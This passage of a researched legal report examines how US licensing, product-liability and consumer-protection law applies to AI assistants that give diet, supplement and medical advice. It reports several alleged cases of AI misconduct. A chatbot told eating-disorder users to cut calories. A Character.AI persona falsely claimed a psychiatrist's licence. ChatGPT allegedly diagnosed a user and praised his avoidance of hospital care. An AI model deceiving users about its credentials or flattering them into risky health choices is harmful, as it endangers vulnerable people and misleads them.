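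*National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reported that the charity took Tessa offline less than a week after announcing that the chatbot would replace its helpline staff. The charity's chief executive, Elizabeth Thompson, blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, Thompson said that the charity's arrangement with the company that ran Tessa left "zero opportunity for generative programming". If so, the charity did not know what its chatbot could do. Trickery also doesn't explain much, because it was ordinary for users to tell Tessa about an eating disorder.

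Cutting calories is standard wellness advice, but Tessa gave it to the people for whom it is most dangerous, and its operator knew that these were its users. A general-purpose assistant often has much less information about its users. Someone with anorexia who asks for a low-calorie meal plan may type the same request as someone whose doctor has told them to lose weight.

Harm of this kind builds up through repetition. One meal plan may do little, but an assistant that sets a new target every week and praises each lost kilogram could do a great deal of harm. Companies now sell assistants that give this kind of continuing attention, such as Google's coach. Researchers cannot detect this harm by rating single answers; they would need to follow the same users for months. Screenshots of Tessa's answers don't show whether anyone ate less because of them.

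### The case for the advice

Whether an assistant's advice is good enough depends partly on what people would otherwise do. Girish Nadkarni, senior author of the ChatGPT Health test, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that "the need for these tools is real" because access to care is limited. Chua and colleagues list convenience, privacy and perceived empathy among the reasons people give for using them. An assistant answers at any hour and will explain something repeatedly. For someone without a doctor or dietitian, the realistic alternative may be a web search or nothing.

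Some evidence also suggests that chatbots can change behaviour for the better. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* cites a meta-analysis of 19 trials that found small to moderate improvements in diet quality and physical activity. An earlier review of nine studies found potential for increasing physical activity, but the studies were too small and too short to support conclusions about diet or weight. The review describes these chatbots mainly as tools with a defined coaching task, so the results may not apply to a general-purpose assistant. The same caution applies to an AI-led diabetes prevention programme tested in a randomised trial and to Therabot, a mental-health chatbot. According to *The risks of AI-generated health advice*, Therabot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a trial, but the trial compared it with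 a waiting list, not ordinary therapy.

Chatbots are sometimes as accurate as human experts, or more accurate. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* compared their answers to questions about weight-loss surgery. The experts answered incorrectly 17% of the time and the chatbots 5%, with no incorrect answers from ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4. The experts did worst on lifestyle questions. A systematic review of ChatGPT's meal plans and dietary advice, summarised in *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents*, found mostly satisfactory accuracy and some results as good as or better than dietitians'. Recent models can also do well on narrow medical questions. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, ChatGPT 5.5 made no clinical errors in 11 answers about a wrist injury, and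 none of the 44 answers from four chatbots was potentially harmful.

These comparisons test a chatbot's knowledge, and the Oxford-led study suggests that people may not benefit from that knowledge. The control group in that study, however, had free access to a good public health website and habitually used it. For people who usually rely on a supplement seller's page or an influencer's video, a chatbot could easily be an improvement.

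On this evidence, "low risk" fairly describes general lifestyle advice to healthy adults, but not advice about supplements and minerals, or advice to people who are pregnant, take insulin, or have kidney disease or an eating disorder. AI assistants give both kinds of advice, often without knowing whether the user is in one of these groups.

### What nobody has counted

Nobody has a reliable count of the people harmed by wellness advice from AI assistants. Chua and colleagues cite the lack of systematic research on consumer use and conclude that the scale of the problem is unknown. Companies that offer wellness products do not have to report injuries to the FDA. The AI Incident Database, a public website that accepts reports of harm involving AI, lists the bromide case, but such collections mostly include events that somebody found remarkable enough to write about.

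Doctors may miss cases too. The man with bromide poisoning initially told the hospital that he took no medicines or supplements. He mentioned sodium bromide and ChatGPT only after treatment had improved his mental state. A patient who faints during a fast may never mention that an AI assistant suggested it, and a doctor has little reason to ask.

Even very rare harm is important because there are so many users. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health and wellness users came to serious harm, that would be 300 people a week. A study of a few hundred answers could not detect a rate that low or rule out one a hundred times higher.

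Data on outcomes are scarce. Researchers know much more about how experts rate an assistant's diet advice than about whether people who follow it for six months lose weight, injure themselves or stop taking a medicine. They have studied exercise advice less than diet advice. *Physiological relevance and generation-level stability of artificial intelligence-generated race-day warm-up and cool-down* reports expert ratings of plans from four chatbots, but the plans were for sprint swimmers on race day. A plan for an inactive 60-year-old with a heart condition would be a more useful test.

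Lawsuits over alleged injuries will reveal some cases, though a complaint contains only one side's account. People are also unlikely to sue over a supplement that did nothing or a year of bad dietary advice that left them slightly worse off.

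## Personalised recommendation: professional licensing, free speech and liability

Many US states require a licence to draw up a diet for a paying client, but a friend who says that fasting worked for them needs none. Somewhere between these two cases, talking about health becomes advising a client, and states regulate it more closely. Licensing law depends on who gives the advice and who receives it, whereas device law depends on what a product is for.

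### Licences for medicine and dietetics

State definitions of medical practice vary but centre on diagnosing and treating disease and prescribing drugs. Unlicensed practice is generally a crime. Dietetics is closer to wellness, and states differ more in how they regulate it. Florida's Dietetics and Nutrition Practice Act covers people who are paid to assess someone's nutritional needs from data, recommend diets, or use such an assessment to advise on what to eat. Knowingly doing this without a licence is a misdemeanour.

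An AI assistant that reads a user's lab results and writes them a diet plan does much of what the Florida Act describes. But legislators had human practitioners in mind, and licence applicants need education and professional experience that software cannot have. A state would therefore have to argue that the company is practising dietetics through its software. A company with a free version could also reply that it is not paid for the advice.

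States can also relax these rules. *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* (Payne, 2026) describes a Utah pilot, begun in January, in which a chatbot made by Doctronic evaluates patients and renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The state's medical licensing board asked for an immediate halt, arguing that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making". The state refused, saying that a doctor oversees renewals in the first phase.

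### The diet coach

The best human comparison for the fasting plan is *Heather Kokesch Del Castillo v. Secretary, Florida Department of Health* (2022), decided by the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Del Castillo ran a health-coaching business, first in California, which did not require a licence, and from 2015 in Florida. She called herself a holistic health coach, not a dietitian, and held a certificate from an online school. New clients filled in a form about past serious illness and recent weight changes, and she then advised them individually on food, exercise and habits. She suggested vitamins to some clients with low energy but told them to consult their doctors first, and she never gave a diagnosis.

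In 2017 a licensed dietitian complained to the Florida Department of Health about Del Castillo. An investigator posed as a client, and Del Castillo had to pay a $500 fine and $254.09 in costs for "providing individualized dietary advice in exchange for compensation in Florida". The opinion does not describe harm to any client.

Del Castillo sued, arguing that her advice was speech and that the First Amendment prevented Florida from requiring a licence for it. The judges disagreed, reasoning that assessing a client's needs and applying the results is occupational conduct, and that the law restricts the accompanying conversation only incidentally. They also considered themselves bound by their court's 2011 ruling upholding Florida's licensing of interior designers.

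Florida had already loosened its law in 2020. Unlicensed people may now give nutrition advice for pay if they do not present themselves as dietitians or nutritionists. The exemption does not apply when the client is under a doctor's direct care for a disease that requires a special diet, not counting obesity or weight loss.

If a human coach like Del Castillo had sold the fasting plan under the law Florida enforced in 2017, she would have needed a licence for all three versions. Since 2020 she could sell the healthy version without one. The diabetes version probably still requires a licence if a doctor is treating the client's diabetes. The insulin version probably does too, because someone on insulin is normally under a doctor's care for a disease in which diet matters, whether or not they tell the coach. A coach who did not know might escape prosecution, since the crime requires knowledge.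 Unlike the FDA's wellness questions, Florida's rule separates the insulin version from the healthy one, because it depends on the client's health rather than the coach's advertising.

The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics' *Florida Licensure Decision* (2022) welcomed the ruling as protection against unqualified practitioners. The academy represents the profession that benefits from the restriction. Del Castillo's practice, with its intake form and referrals to doctors, was also more careful than the software in the insulin version. Still, a licence, unlike a wellness label, assures clients that an outside body has checked the adviser's training and can revoke the licence.

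### Publishing and advising

Lawyers often look to investment advice for the line between general information and personal advice. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Securities and Exchange Commission had revoked Lowe's registration as an investment adviser and tried to stop him from publishing stock newsletters. The Supreme Court ruled for Lowe, reading the federal statute on investment advisers as covering people who provide "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns" and as exempting genuine publications that circulate regularly to the general public. Because the Court decided the case on the wording of the statute, it left the First Amendment question open.

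Three justices would have held, in an opinion by Justice White, that someone practises a profession when they take a client's affairs "personally in hand" and purport to exercise judgement for the client in light of the client's circumstances. In their view, a licensing rule for such people does not need to pass First Amendment scrutiny. If the speaker has no such connection with a client, the government is regulating speech itself.

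On this test, the statement that soluble fibre can lower cholesterol resembles Lowe's newsletter. The fasting plan is much closer to personal advice, because the assistant has read one person's records and proposes what that person should do. The company's best reply is that it does not purport to exercise judgement for anyone, as its disclaimer states, but selling the plan as personal weakens that reply.

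White's test usefully describes the difference between publishing and advising, but it no longer determines how much protection the advice gets. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with weaker protection. The Eleventh Circuit had drawn that category from White's opinion. It later upheld Florida's dietetics law only because its earlier interior-design ruling had also rested on a second ground, that the law regulated conduct.

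### *Chiles v. Salazar*

That second basis is now less secure. The Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on 31 March 2026, concerned Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who works only by talking with clients. A 2019 state law barred counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support a minor's exploration of identity or gender transition. Lower courts treated the law as regulating professional conduct and affecting speech only incidentally, so they asked only whether it was rational.

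The justices held, by eight votes to one, that the lower courts should have applied a much more demanding test. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that Chiles's words do not become conduct just because the state calls them a treatment. Courts should ask whether the law regulates speech "in the case at hand", even if it mostly regulates conduct in other cases. Colorado's law also favoured one opinion over another, which the First Amendment almost never allows. The justices returned the case to the lower courts.

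Colorado had compared its law with three older kinds of regulation, and the majority's answers bear directly on wellness advice:

- Licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications a professional must have. They do not automatically let a state dictate the professional's opinions.
- Informed-consent laws require doctors to explain a procedure and its risks. They regulate speech connected with a physical act.
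- Malpractice law imposes liability only when a breach of duty has caused an injury, and these demands for proof leave room for speech.

Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed with the result but wrote that a law that restricted speech on a subject without favouring one viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". Justice Jackson dissented, arguing that states have long regulated treatment, including treatment that consists of words, and that the majority had ignored the medical setting in which Chiles speaks.

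Del Castillo also worked mainly by talking to clients, so the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning that her work was conduct is hard to reconcile with *Chiles*. The result may well stand anyway, because Florida's law sets qualifications and lets a licensed dietitian recommend or oppose fasting. Rules about the content of advice are more vulnerable to challenge. If a state barred AI assistants from recommending fasting to people on insulin but let them advise against it, a company could argue that the state was favouring one viewpoint, as Colorado had. A rule that an assistant must check the medication list before writing any diet plan would be easier to defend, because it governs what the software does before it answers.

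### Whether an assistant's output is protected speech

All of this assumes that an assistant's output counts as somebody's speech, which *Chiles* did not address. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, thinks the ruling protects AI output, and argues that states can no longer defend a law barring AI systems from making certain recommendations by calling it regulation of business conduct.

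This argument has some force. The First Amendment protects companies that publish books and newsletters, and users have an interest in receiving information. But the majority opinion rests on the right of "every individual to decide for himself" how to speak. Chiles has opinions about counselling and chooses her words. A company usually does not know what its assistant will tell a particular user, and the assistant may express a view that nobody at the company holds. A court could therefore protect general answers much as it protects a reference book, while treating a personalised plan as the operation of a product.

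The free-speech argument could also work against companies. A company that challenges a state restriction by claiming the output as its own speech will find it harder to disown that output when it causes harm. The output could also become evidence of intended use, because the FDA treats a company's statements as such evidence.

### The bans on AI therapy

By November 2026, seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025, for example, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative and supporting work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations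 with clients. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

Despite its title, the Illinois Act largely does not restrict wellness products. It exempts self-help materials and educational resources that are available to the public and do not purport to offer therapy. Nevada's 2025 law has a similar exception. A company can therefore rely on its own description of the product, much as it can in device law. The Illinois exemption fits a meditation recording better than a personal conversation. Illinois defines therapy broadly enough to include services that improve someone's mental health, so the definition could cover an assistant that discusses a user's stress every night. The assistant's answers are also not obviously "materials".

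Elsewhere, the product's behaviour may matter more. In *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* (2026), Hogan Lovells advises companies to consider whether marketing, users' experiences or outputs imply clinical authority or therapeutic support. This is guidance on assessing legal risk, not a settled test.

These bans do not cover the fasting plan, since diet and exercise advice is not therapy. They may also face First Amendment challenges. A state could defend a ban as a viewpoint-neutral rule about qualifications. But Colorado conceded in *Chiles* that life coaches and other unlicensed people may give the advice it barred Chiles from giving. A chatbot company could ask why the state lets unlicensed people give advice that it forbids software to give.

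### The chatbot that claimed to be a psychiatrist

Some states also have laws against presenting a chatbot as a clinician, but Pennsylvania relied on its ordinary medical licensing law when it sued Character Technologies on 5 May 2026. The company runs Character.AI, where users create characters for others to talk to. Payne reports that a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and found Emilie, a character with about 45,000 interactions. When the investigator mentioned feeling sad and tired, Emilie suggested depression. The complaint alleges that Emilie then claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and supplied a false licence number. The state and its medical board are seeking a court order to stop the practice.

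Character Technologies replied that the characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. Randi Seigel, a health-care lawyer, notes that a user created Emilie, so the case also raises the question of how closely a company must police what its users build.

Pennsylvania can rely on Emilie's false claim to hold a licence, without showing that the advice was wrong or hurt anyone. That makes the case simpler than one against an assistant that calls itself a wellness tool and claims no qualifications. Chris Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, argues that a product can attempt to practise medicine, and so fall under licensing law, and still be a medical device.

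### The suits against OpenAI

Private plaintiffs are now making similar arguments about advice that allegedly did cause harm. The most detailed account is the complaint in Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026), filed in San Francisco in July. No court has tested its allegations.

Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, began using ChatGPT in June 2024 for questions about geography, politics and the Bible. He also asked general questions about a bowel condition and a prostate condition that his doctors had identified. In October he asked why his thigh went numb, and ChatGPT advised him to consult a health-care provider. According to the complaint, ChatGPT gave this kind of advice less often as the conversations grew longer, and by March 2025 it was giving him a diet, a list of supplements and a dosing schedule for two of them.

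In June 2025 Winters had several severe dizzy spells, one while he was preaching. Emergency staff examined him that day and told him he appeared stable. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT then diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to stay in a recliner. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, it allegedly called his choice "incredibly brave". On 13 July he was taken to hospital with massive blood clots in both lungs. His doctors attributed them to immobility, and one wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

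These conversations allegedly moved from general information to personalised recommendations, and then to diagnosis and treatment, with no clear break between them. Much of the advice would also pass as wellness advice out of context. ChatGPT told Winters to rest, drink fluids and do breathing exercises, which could be harmless advice for someone who was merely tired.

OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports the company's response in May to a suit over a fatal overdose. A spokesperson said that the conversations took place on a version no longer available, that ChatGPT is "not a substitute for medical or mental health care", and that the company had kept improving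 its responses in sensitive situations with help from mental health experts. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the family, told Futurism (*Not a Doctor*) that a licensed doctor who had recommended the same drugs would face severe consequences.

Two suits reported in October 2026 concern medicines. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that kept her alive, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. In the other, brought under California law, 39-year-old David Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosage instructions and reassured him when he went against his doctor. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports that he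 was in hospital with mental health problems soon after he started using ChatGPT.

Changing a drug dose is well beyond wellness advice, so these two cases could succeed without settling anything about diet plans. But if courts accept that a company can practise medicine through its chatbot, plaintiffs could make the same argument about dietetics.

### What an injured user has to prove

Winters combines claims that require proof of different things. A missing licence does not by itself show that the advice was careless or that it caused the injury. The licensing claim may still help a plaintiff, because courts can hold someone who acts as a doctor to a doctor's standard of care.

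Suppose a user followed the insulin version of the fasting plan and ended up in hospital with dangerously low blood sugar.

| Claim | What the user must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed the user a duty of care and breached it, and the breach caused the injury | Whether to judge the company as a dietitian or as a software maker |
| Defective design | The assistant is a product, its design was unsafe, and the design caused the injury | Whether advice counts as a product |
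| Failure to warn | The company did not warn adequately of a danger it knew or should have known about, and a proper warning would have prevented the injury | Whether a general disclaimer is warning enough |

The user has a good case that the assistant's design was defective. California courts may ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether its design created risks that outweighed its benefits. Many people would expect the assistant to check their medication list, and asking about insulin would add almost no burden. The company would reply that the user knew about the insulin and had read the advice to consult a doctor. These arguments may reduce the compensation without defeating the claim.

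It is less certain that the assistant's advice counts as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product-liability claim by two mushroom hunters who had relied on an encyclopedia, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The judges held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but they distinguished books from aeronautical charts and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might be more like a chart. The fasting plan resembles both a book and a chart. Plaintiffs in other chatbot cases are also making product-liability claims. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) gives the example of *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, a family's 2025 suit over a suicide.

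Causation may be the hardest part of Winters's case. He blames the clots on weeks in the recliner, but his complaint also includes his doctors' view that smaller clots may have caused the earlier dizziness. If so, he may already have been ill when ChatGPT told him to rest, and his stronger argument would be that it delayed his treatment. He would then have to show that he would otherwise have seen a doctor in time. OpenAI could point out that emergency staff had found him stable and that people around him were urging him to get help. Winters could answer that ChatGPT persuaded him to ignore them. Because the conversations were saved, the court has much better evidence of what the chatbot told him than doctors had in the bromide case.

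### Compensation afterwards, or rules beforehand

As in the EU, liability does not depend on whether the assistant is a medical device, so a court can look at the whole conversation and the person's actual health. *Chiles* suggests that liability for proven injury is easier to reconcile with free speech than rules about what an adviser may say.

But compensation comes only after someone has suffered an injury, linked it to the advice and found a lawyer. It does nothing for a user who cannot show which advice made them ill. Rules that apply beforehand could protect people who would never sue, but they can also block useful advice, and the regulator has to decide what counts as safe before it has seen much harm. Licensing had this effect in Florida's case against Del Castillo, where it stopped a careful coach from working as she had, although there was no evidence of injury.

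The threat of lawsuits can change products before any verdict. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026) advises companies to treat the Winters case as an early warning and review their governance, disclosures and procedures for escalating urgent cases. Companies could respond by building better checks or, more cheaply, by adding longer disclaimers.

As well as damages, Winters has asked the court to halt Health in ChatGPT until independent auditors verify that it is safe, according to SiliconANGLE. This would amount to premarket review by court order for a product that the FDA has not reviewed. His evidence concerns GPT-4o, whereas Health in ChatGPT launched a year after his injury, with newer models and access to records. A judge who granted the request would have to decide what the auditors should test and how many dangerous answers to allow.

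## Health claims: what consumer-protection law can reach

A private lawsuit like Winters's requires an injured person who has found a lawyer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can sue a company under consumer-protection law without such a plaintiff, and their powers do not depend on whether its product is a medical device. The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and states have similar laws.

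### The FTC's standard for health claims

A health claim is a statement to consumers about what a product does for health. A company must have evidence for the claim, called substantiation, before making it. The FTC does not approve claims in advance. Its staff's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (December 2022) explains how much evidence is enough.

The FTC requires health claims to be backed by "competent and reliable scientific evidence", meaning research that experts in the field have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The research must also be strong enough to support the claim in light of what else scientists know about the subject. For a claimed health benefit, FTC staff generally expect randomised controlled trials in people. Customer testimonials and satisfaction surveys are never enough.

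Before looking at the evidence, the FTC works out what the company has claimed. Unlike in device law, the company's intent does not matter. The claim is the "net impression" that reasonable consumers take from the whole advertisement, including the product's name and pictures. An advertisement for a supplement called Cold Away that shows people sneezing conveys the claim that it prevents colds, even if the text mentions only the immune system. Google tells customers that its coach gives them a team that includes a "medical expert". The FDA would consider what use Google intends, while the FTC would consider what customers think they are getting. Google could reply that nobody takes the phrase literally.

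A disclaimer does not protect a company if it contradicts the company's own claim. The guidance describes a smartphone app that promises to clear acne with flashing lights and adds, in equally large type, that it is for entertainment and does not treat any medical condition. Staff consider that disclaimer ineffective. By the same reasoning, the words "for general wellness" would not protect a company whose advertisement promised lower blood sugar.

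The FTC's standard also prohibits some claims that the FDA's general wellness policy permits. FTC staff regard words such as "may" and "helps", which the FDA asks for in claims about disease, as too vague to warn consumers that the evidence is weak. In one of their examples, a brain-training company accurately quotes a medical institution's advice to keep the mind active, but still has to test its own programme. A calorie-tracking app could therefore satisfy the FDA with evidence that healthy eating helps people with diabetes, yet violate the FTC's standard because nobody has shown that the app itself helps them.

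Lawyers for the industry dispute how much evidence the law requires. Kelley Drye's *Misguided* argues that FTC staff are trying to require more evidence after courts rejected earlier attempts, and that the agency's 1998 guide was more flexible. The objection has some basis, since a federal appeals court ruled in a 2015 case about pomegranate juice that the FTC could demand one randomised trial for disease claims but not two. The staff guidance lacks the force of law, so a judge would decide how much evidence a contested sleep or weight-loss claim needs.

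### Lumosity

The FTC's 2016 case against Lumos Labs is the closest completed example for wellness software. The company sold Lumosity, a set of 40 online games, for $14.95 a month or $299.95 for life. It promised that a few 10- to 15-minute sessions a week would let users reach their "full potential in every aspect of life". It also bought hundreds of search keywords related to memory, dementia and Alzheimer's disease.

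According to the FTC, the company claimed that the games would improve performance at work, in school and in sport, delay age-related decline and protect against dementia. It also claimed that they would reduce impairment caused by conditions such as stroke and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and that scientific studies proved these benefits. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate studies to support these claims. It also alleged that some testimonials on the website came from contests whose prizes included an iPad and a trip to San Francisco.

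Lumos Labs settled under a court order that set a judgment of $50 million but suspended all except $2 million because the company could not pay more. The company had to tell subscribers about the case and give them an easy way to cancel. It could keep selling the games, but the order required the company and its two founders to have competent and reliable scientific evidence before making further claims about everyday performance, cognitive decline or other health conditions.

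The FTC alleged that the company lacked the evidence its claims required. This is usually much easier to show than that the games were useless, which the FTC did not have to prove. A company that advertises that its AI coach improves sleep could face the same kind of case. It may have to pay less, however, because in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's usual way of obtaining refunds directly from federal courts.

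### When the assistant makes the claim

Lumos Labs wrote its own advertisements, but when an AI assistant tells one user that "this supplement will improve your sleep," nobody at the AI company wrote that sentence. It is unsettled whether the sentence is a health claim by the company that runs the assistant.

AI-generated health advice is arguably the company's own advertising claim, because users see a confident statement on the company's screen and under its brand. The FTC judges claims by how consumers understand them, so the lack of a human author need not matter. FTC staff also define advertising broadly, to include digital content and any other method a marketer uses to increase demand for its products. The ban on deceptive practices is not limited to advertising.

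The opposing argument is that advertising promotes something the advertiser wants to sell. A company with no stake in supplements resembles a magazine whose columnist recommends magnesium, and the FTC does not ask magazines for clinical trials. The evidence rule is also hard to apply, because a company must have its evidence before it makes a claim and cannot know in advance what its assistant will tell millions of people. If every answer needed a clinical trial, companies would be safest refusing all health questions. Courts also allow more regulation of commercial speech than of other speech, and an answer that doesn't promote a product for sale is hard to describe as commercial.

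The second argument seems stronger when nothing is for sale, but it is much weaker once the company profits from the recommendation. A shop assistant who rings up a pill and says it will help you sleep is making a sales pitch. FTC staff hold everyone who takes part in marketing responsible for checking the evidence, and the agency has pursued advertising agencies, retailers and paid endorsers as well as manufacturers. An AI company that takes a commission on supplements would struggle to explain why it is different.

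An assistant can also make claims about itself. A statement such as "I have checked your medicines, and this plan is safe for you" describes the service the company sells, so the comparison with a magazine doesn't apply.

| Statement | Source | Does the FTC's evidence rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| "Our coach improves your sleep" | The company's advertisement | Yes |
| "I have checked your medicines, and this plan is safe for you" | The assistant | Probably |
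| "This supplement will improve your sleep", with a link that earns the company a commission | The assistant | Probably |
| "This supplement will improve your sleep", with nothing for sale | The assistant | Doubtful |

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement warning companies that they risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The proposal is not specifically about health advice, but if an altered answer can deceive, deception law can reach AI outputs. But the deception might be the company's failure to tell users about the steering rather than the content of any one answer. The proposal could also create problems for states that want safer health advice, since a law requiring assistants to change what they say about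 fasting would also steer their outputs.

Even if the FTC won the legal argument, it would have trouble finding the claims. Unlike television advertisements, which anyone can watch, an assistant's answers are private and differ from user to user, so the agency would have to demand chat records or run its own tests.

### The rules for the supplement itself

A supplement maker works under stricter rules than an AI assistant that recommends its product. Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, the maker may print a claim about the structure or function of the body on the label, such as "supports restful sleep", without the FDA's approval. It must have evidence to support the claim, notify the FDA, and print a disclaimer that the agency has not evaluated the statement and that the product is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease. A maker that claimed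 on the label that its product cures insomnia would be selling an unapproved drug.

The FTC applies the same evidence test to advertising claims about body functions and diseases, and it looks for disease claims that an advertisement only implies. The 1994 Act does not govern how the agency judges advertisements.

AI companies' wellness disclaimers closely resemble the one on a supplement bottle. In both cases, a company avoids premarket review by disclaiming any role in treating disease. But in return, the supplement maker must have evidence for its claim and notify the FDA, among other duties. The FDA's general wellness policy requires neither when a company claims to support sleep or weight loss, which leaves the FTC to require evidence.

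An assistant might also tell a user that a herbal pill will cure their insomnia, a claim the pill's maker is not allowed to make. The maker would gain a customer without having made the claim itself. If the maker had paid for or supplied that answer, the FTC could treat it as the maker's advertising, because the FTC staff's definition of advertising covers promotion through intermediaries. If the model only learned the claim from its training data, perhaps neither the maker nor the company behind the assistant is responsible under the rules on claims.

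### Unfairness and its limits

The FTC can act against an unfair practice even when no one has made a false statement. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC could apply this test directly to an assistant's advice, without deciding whether an answer is a claim.

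Congress deliberately made the unfairness test demanding. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes how the agency proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children in 1978. The Washington Post's editorial board objected that the proposal would turn the FTC into a "great national nanny", and Congress curbed the agency's powers. In 1994, Congress wrote the three-part definition of unfairness into the statute.

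Much bad wellness advice would not meet the injury requirement. Someone who takes a useless supplement for a month loses a little money, and a poor exercise plan may do no measurable harm. Small losses across many consumers can add up to a substantial injury, but the FTC would need evidence of how many people acted on the advice, and nobody collects it. A company would also argue that users can avoid harm by checking with a doctor, and that free advice at any hour benefits millions.

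The unfairness theory works better for hidden and serious dangers. Users cannot reasonably avoid a mistake they cannot detect, and an assistant's benefits do not depend on skipping an inexpensive safety check.

### What the FTC has done about AI since 2025

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. The inquiry focuses on children and teenagers. The orders gather information and do not accuse the companies of breaking the law. According to Hogan Lovells, the FDA, members of Congress and state attorneys general were also examining chatbot safety that year.

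The FTC has continued to pursue false claims about what AI can do. In August 2026 it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over allegations that they deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening" (FTC, 2026). The case did not involve health, but the same legal theory would work equally well against a company that exaggerated what its health coach does.

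None of these actions concerned the quality of diet or exercise advice, and the FTC has been loosening its rules in other areas. In September it withdrew a policy on data breaches at health apps, as Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule* reports. For now, the states are enforcing more actively.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. It describes advertisements in which ChatGPT writes recipes and self-care plans, and cites social-media posts that present ChatGPT as a way to manage health care. It also cites Altman's description of one model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida objects that the advertisements never mention that ChatGPT can be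 wrong.

The state then uses ChatGPT's answers to show that the marketing is false. It cites the case of Sam Nelson, a teenager who died after ChatGPT allegedly told him it was safe to combine the anti-anxiety drug Xanax with kratom, which is sold as a supplement. It also cites a test in which researchers posing as teenagers received personalised plans for calorie-restricted diets. Because the state challenges claims made in the advertising and uses the outputs as evidence that those claims are false, it avoids the question of whether an output is itself a claim by the company.

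Florida's scientific evidence is weaker than its complaint suggests. The complaint cites the Oxford-led randomised study as evidence that AI misdiagnoses people as often as they misdiagnose themselves, which understates how badly chatbot users did at naming conditions. But OpenAI could answer that much of the failure came from how people used the chatbots, and that it has since replaced the model the researchers tested.

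The complaint pleads unfairness in one sentence, asserting that consumers suffer substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefit. A court will want more than this assertion for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately in their own courts, but that they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, and also of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice, and encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions. *Kansas AG moves to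 sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa also accuses the company of failing to provide proper warnings. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

OpenAI responded that ChatGPT has built-in protections for children, including measures to reduce teenagers' exposure to content about eating disorders. In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) quotes a spokesperson who favours policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". In court, OpenAI will probably also argue that words like "safe" and "reliable" are too general to be false. That defence is stronger for a mission statement than for an advertisement showing ChatGPT handling a particular health task.

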